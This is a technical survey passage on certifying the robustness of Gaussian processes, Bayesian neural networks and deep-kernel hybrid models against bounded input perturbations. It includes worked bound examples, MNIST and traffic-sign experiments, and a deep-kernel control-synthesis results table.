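Cardelli and colleagues tested the bound on a regression problem with two inputs and 128 training points. They tested it at the origin, where the mean is nearly flat and the variance is low, and at (3, 3), where the mean changes quickly and the variance is high. They let each coordinate change by 0.1 and compared the bound with 10,000 sampled functions, each evaluated at 2,025 grid points. The bound was closer to the sampled result at the origin, and they note that higher variance generally makes it looser. They show the gap only in a chart. Sampling can miss a peak between grid points, which may account for part of the gap.

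The two-point example shows how large the gap can get. For the test input 1.1 and T = [0.8, 1.4], the exact values are M = 0.12, ξ = 0.081 and a largest distance of 0.55, with K = 1. These values give an integral term of 4.6, although the expected supremum is about 0.23. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for any δ below 4.7. It guarantees a probability of at most 0.1% only once δ reaches about 5.8, whereas the true probability is already about 0.1% at δ = 1. The guarantee is useless here because the training values are only −1 and +1.

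Branch and bound can't fix this, because M, ξ and the distance are already exact and the slack comes from Dudley's inequality. The integral term shrinks almost in proportion to the largest distance in T, so the bound becomes useful where the training data tightly constrain the function.

### Gaussian processes that represent infinitely wide networks

The larger experiment used GPs that correspond to infinitely wide networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, u) for an input u. The kernel of such a GP is a fixed formula with no learned features. If the network has no bias terms, one layer gives two images at an angle β to each other a correlation of

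(sin β + (π − β) cos β) / π

Each further layer applies the same formula to the angle that the previous layer produced. Two images at right angles have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.87 after ten.

Cardelli and colleagues trained these GPs on MNIST with the class labels as regression targets. Accuracy ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. For the main analysis, they used 1,000 training images and a kernel with two hidden layers. They selected 14 SIFT patches from three test images, with up to five patches per image. They then bounded the probability that the output for the correct class would drop by more than δ when each pixel in a single patch could change by up to 0.05 or 0.15.

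Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.15 almost doubled the bound for some patches and barely changed it for others. A patch's SIFT strength was not clearly related to its robustness, which weakens the case for choosing pixels with SIFT, as the later classifier experiments did. Cardelli and colleagues did not measure how loose the bound was on these images, because sampling would need a fine grid over many pixels. Some of the differences between patches may therefore come from looseness in the bound.

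They also computed the highest latent variance that an attacker could reach by changing the strongest patch, divided by the variance of the original image. This ratio rose with more training images and fell quickly to a plateau as they added layers. They suggest that variance thresholds therefore detect attacks less well in deeper architectures. A possible reason is that a deep kernel makes even unrelated images look alike, as the correlations above show. But a high ratio only means that some altered images have a high variance, and an HCLU attack avoids those.

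### Why this does not certify a class

The MNIST outputs are regression values, not class probabilities. In a GP classifier, the Laplace approximation or EP approximates the latent function's posterior with a Gaussian, so the theorem could bound changes in that function. But the same latent change can change the class probability by very different amounts. With the probit curve, a fall from 4 to 3 lowers the probability by about 0.001, while a fall from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers it from 0.69 to 0.31 and changes the class. Patanè and colleagues state that the method cannot be applied to GP classification because the posterior there is not Gaussian.

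With a Gaussian approximation and two classes, the theorem can certify the label indirectly, but this gains nothing because M alone is enough. The mean of a Gaussian is also its median, so if a drop of more than δ has a probability below one half, the latent mean cannot drop by more than δ. If δ is also smaller than the latent mean at x*, the class cannot change. At the test input 1.1, the latent mean is 1.02 and M is 0.12, so the label is safe throughout T, although the theorem gives no guarantee at any δ below 4.7.

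### Both guarantees for Bayesian neural networks

Wicker and colleagues compute both guarantees for BNNs. They draw sets of weights from the posterior, place a box around each, and bound the network's output over all weights in the box and all inputs in T. For probabilistic robustness, they add up the posterior probability of the boxes in which every output is safe. For decision robustness, they average the worst class probability in each box and assume the worst value, zero, for weights outside the boxes. If the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and the worst class probability in each is 0.85, the averaged prediction is at least 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765.

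In the experiments on two classes of traffic signs, every pixel could change by up to 2/255. For one speed-limit sign, the probability of the correct class stayed at 0.81 or more. For a nonsense sign, no class could reach a probability of 0.75, which certifies that the model stays uncertain. The largest network had 471,000 parameters and 2,352 inputs, whereas the GP experiments let only ten pixels vary, but the useful certificates at that size depended on adversarial training. *BNN-DP* (2023) also certifies the averaged decision, by solving a smaller problem for each layer in turn.

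These methods work on network weights, so they do not apply to a GP on raw inputs, but similar techniques can bound the layers below the GP in a hybrid network.

### Enclosing the features of a hybrid network

Because the GP in a hybrid network receives only the feature vector h(x), a certificate needs two steps. The first finds a simple set Z, usually a box, that contains every feature vector the network can produce from inputs in T. The second bounds the latent mean and variance over Z. These bounds hold for every input in T because Z contains all of their feature vectors, but Z may also contain vectors that no input in T produces.

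Suppose a small network computes h(x) = 1 − 1.2|x| with two ReLU units, using |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and passes the result to the GP from the two-point example. For T = [−0.5, 0.5], the features lie between 0.4 and 1, and the probability of class +1 is at least 0.68. The simplest enclosure bounds each unit separately. Each unit can reach 0.5, so the enclosure allows their sum to reach 1 and the feature to fall to −0.2. At −0.2, the GP gives class +1 a probability of 0.40, so the certificate fails even if the second step is exact.

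Splitting T at 0 leaves only one unit active in each half, so both halves give the exact range of 0.4 to 1, which certifies the label. Splitting Z does not help, because −0.2 remains in one of the pieces.

Straight-line bounds solve the problem without a split. On T, max(0, x) is at most 0.25 + 0.5x and max(0, −x) is at most 0.25 − 0.5x. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms, so the sum is at most 0.5 and the feature is at least 0.4. The result is rarely this exact for larger networks, and slack from one layer widens the ranges that enter the next. With several features, a box also ignores how they depend on each other. For example, if two features both equal x, the reachable vectors form a diagonal line, but the box around it is a square.

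The constraint against feature collapse gives an even simpler enclosure, but this enclosure can be very loose. The worst-case stretching factor for ten residual layers is 58, so an input change of 0.1 could move the features by up to 5.8, nearly six length-scales when ℓ = 1.

### Deep kernel learning for control

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, implemented both steps for regression. Their hybrid networks model how a system, such as a car, moves from one state to the next. They divide the state space into regions, bound the network on each region with linear functions, and enclose the resulting features in a box. They then use the methods of Patanè and colleagues to bound the GP mean and variance over that box. From these bounds they calculate a range for the probability of moving from one region to another, and existing software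 uses these ranges to choose a controller.

The table compares three models of a car with three state variables. The times are for the initial division into 20,482 regions. "Undecided" is the share of the state space where, after two rounds of splitting regions, the bounds were inconclusive about whether the controller meets its specification with at least 95% probability.

| Model | Bounding the network | Bounding the GP | Undecided |
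| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GP on the raw state | none needed | 4,866 minutes | 19.9% |
| Hybrid, all features in every GP | 419 minutes | 64 minutes | 22.9% |
| Hybrid, one feature per GP | 419 minutes | 9 minutes | 13.3% |

The learned features made the GP far easier to bound, especially with only one feature per GP. Most of the remaining time was spent bounding the network, and Reed and colleagues name the network's linear bounds as the main source of looseness. With five state variables, bounding the network took 260 minutes and bounding the GP took less than 6. After two rounds, 39% of the space was still undecided.

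The guarantee assumes that the real system is a plausible draw from the learned GP. In one of the four modes of a two-dimensional system, only 21% of the model's two-standard-deviation intervals contained the true value, when about 95% should have. Adding a layer or changing the training settings fixed this. A certificate for the original model would have been mathematically correct but misleading about the real system.

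Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, drop this assumption. They require instead that measurement noise never exceeds a known size and that the true function's complexity, measured by a norm that depends on the kernel, is at most B. The error of the predicted mean is then bounded by

|μ(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(B² − c) + Λ(x)

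Here c is the part of B² that the data account for, and Λ(x) is the largest error that the noise can cause. This bound holds at every input in the permitted region. A tighter version holds with a chosen probability at each input separately, so it does not guarantee that a whole region is safe. Both versions work with deep kernels, but only for regression.

### The missing classifier

A limited search for work from 2024 to 2026 found no certified deep-kernel classifier. For two classes, turning bounds on the latent mean and variance into certificates looks like a small step, because methods for GP classifiers already do this. Bounding the features of a whole image tightly enough is likely to be harder, since the control systems had at most five state variables.

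SNGP may be easier to certify than other hybrids. Its default rescaling by the variance doesn't change the predicted class, so an ordinary neural-network verifier that can handle a cosine layer would be enough to certify the label. Certifying SNGP's confidence would also require bounding the variance.
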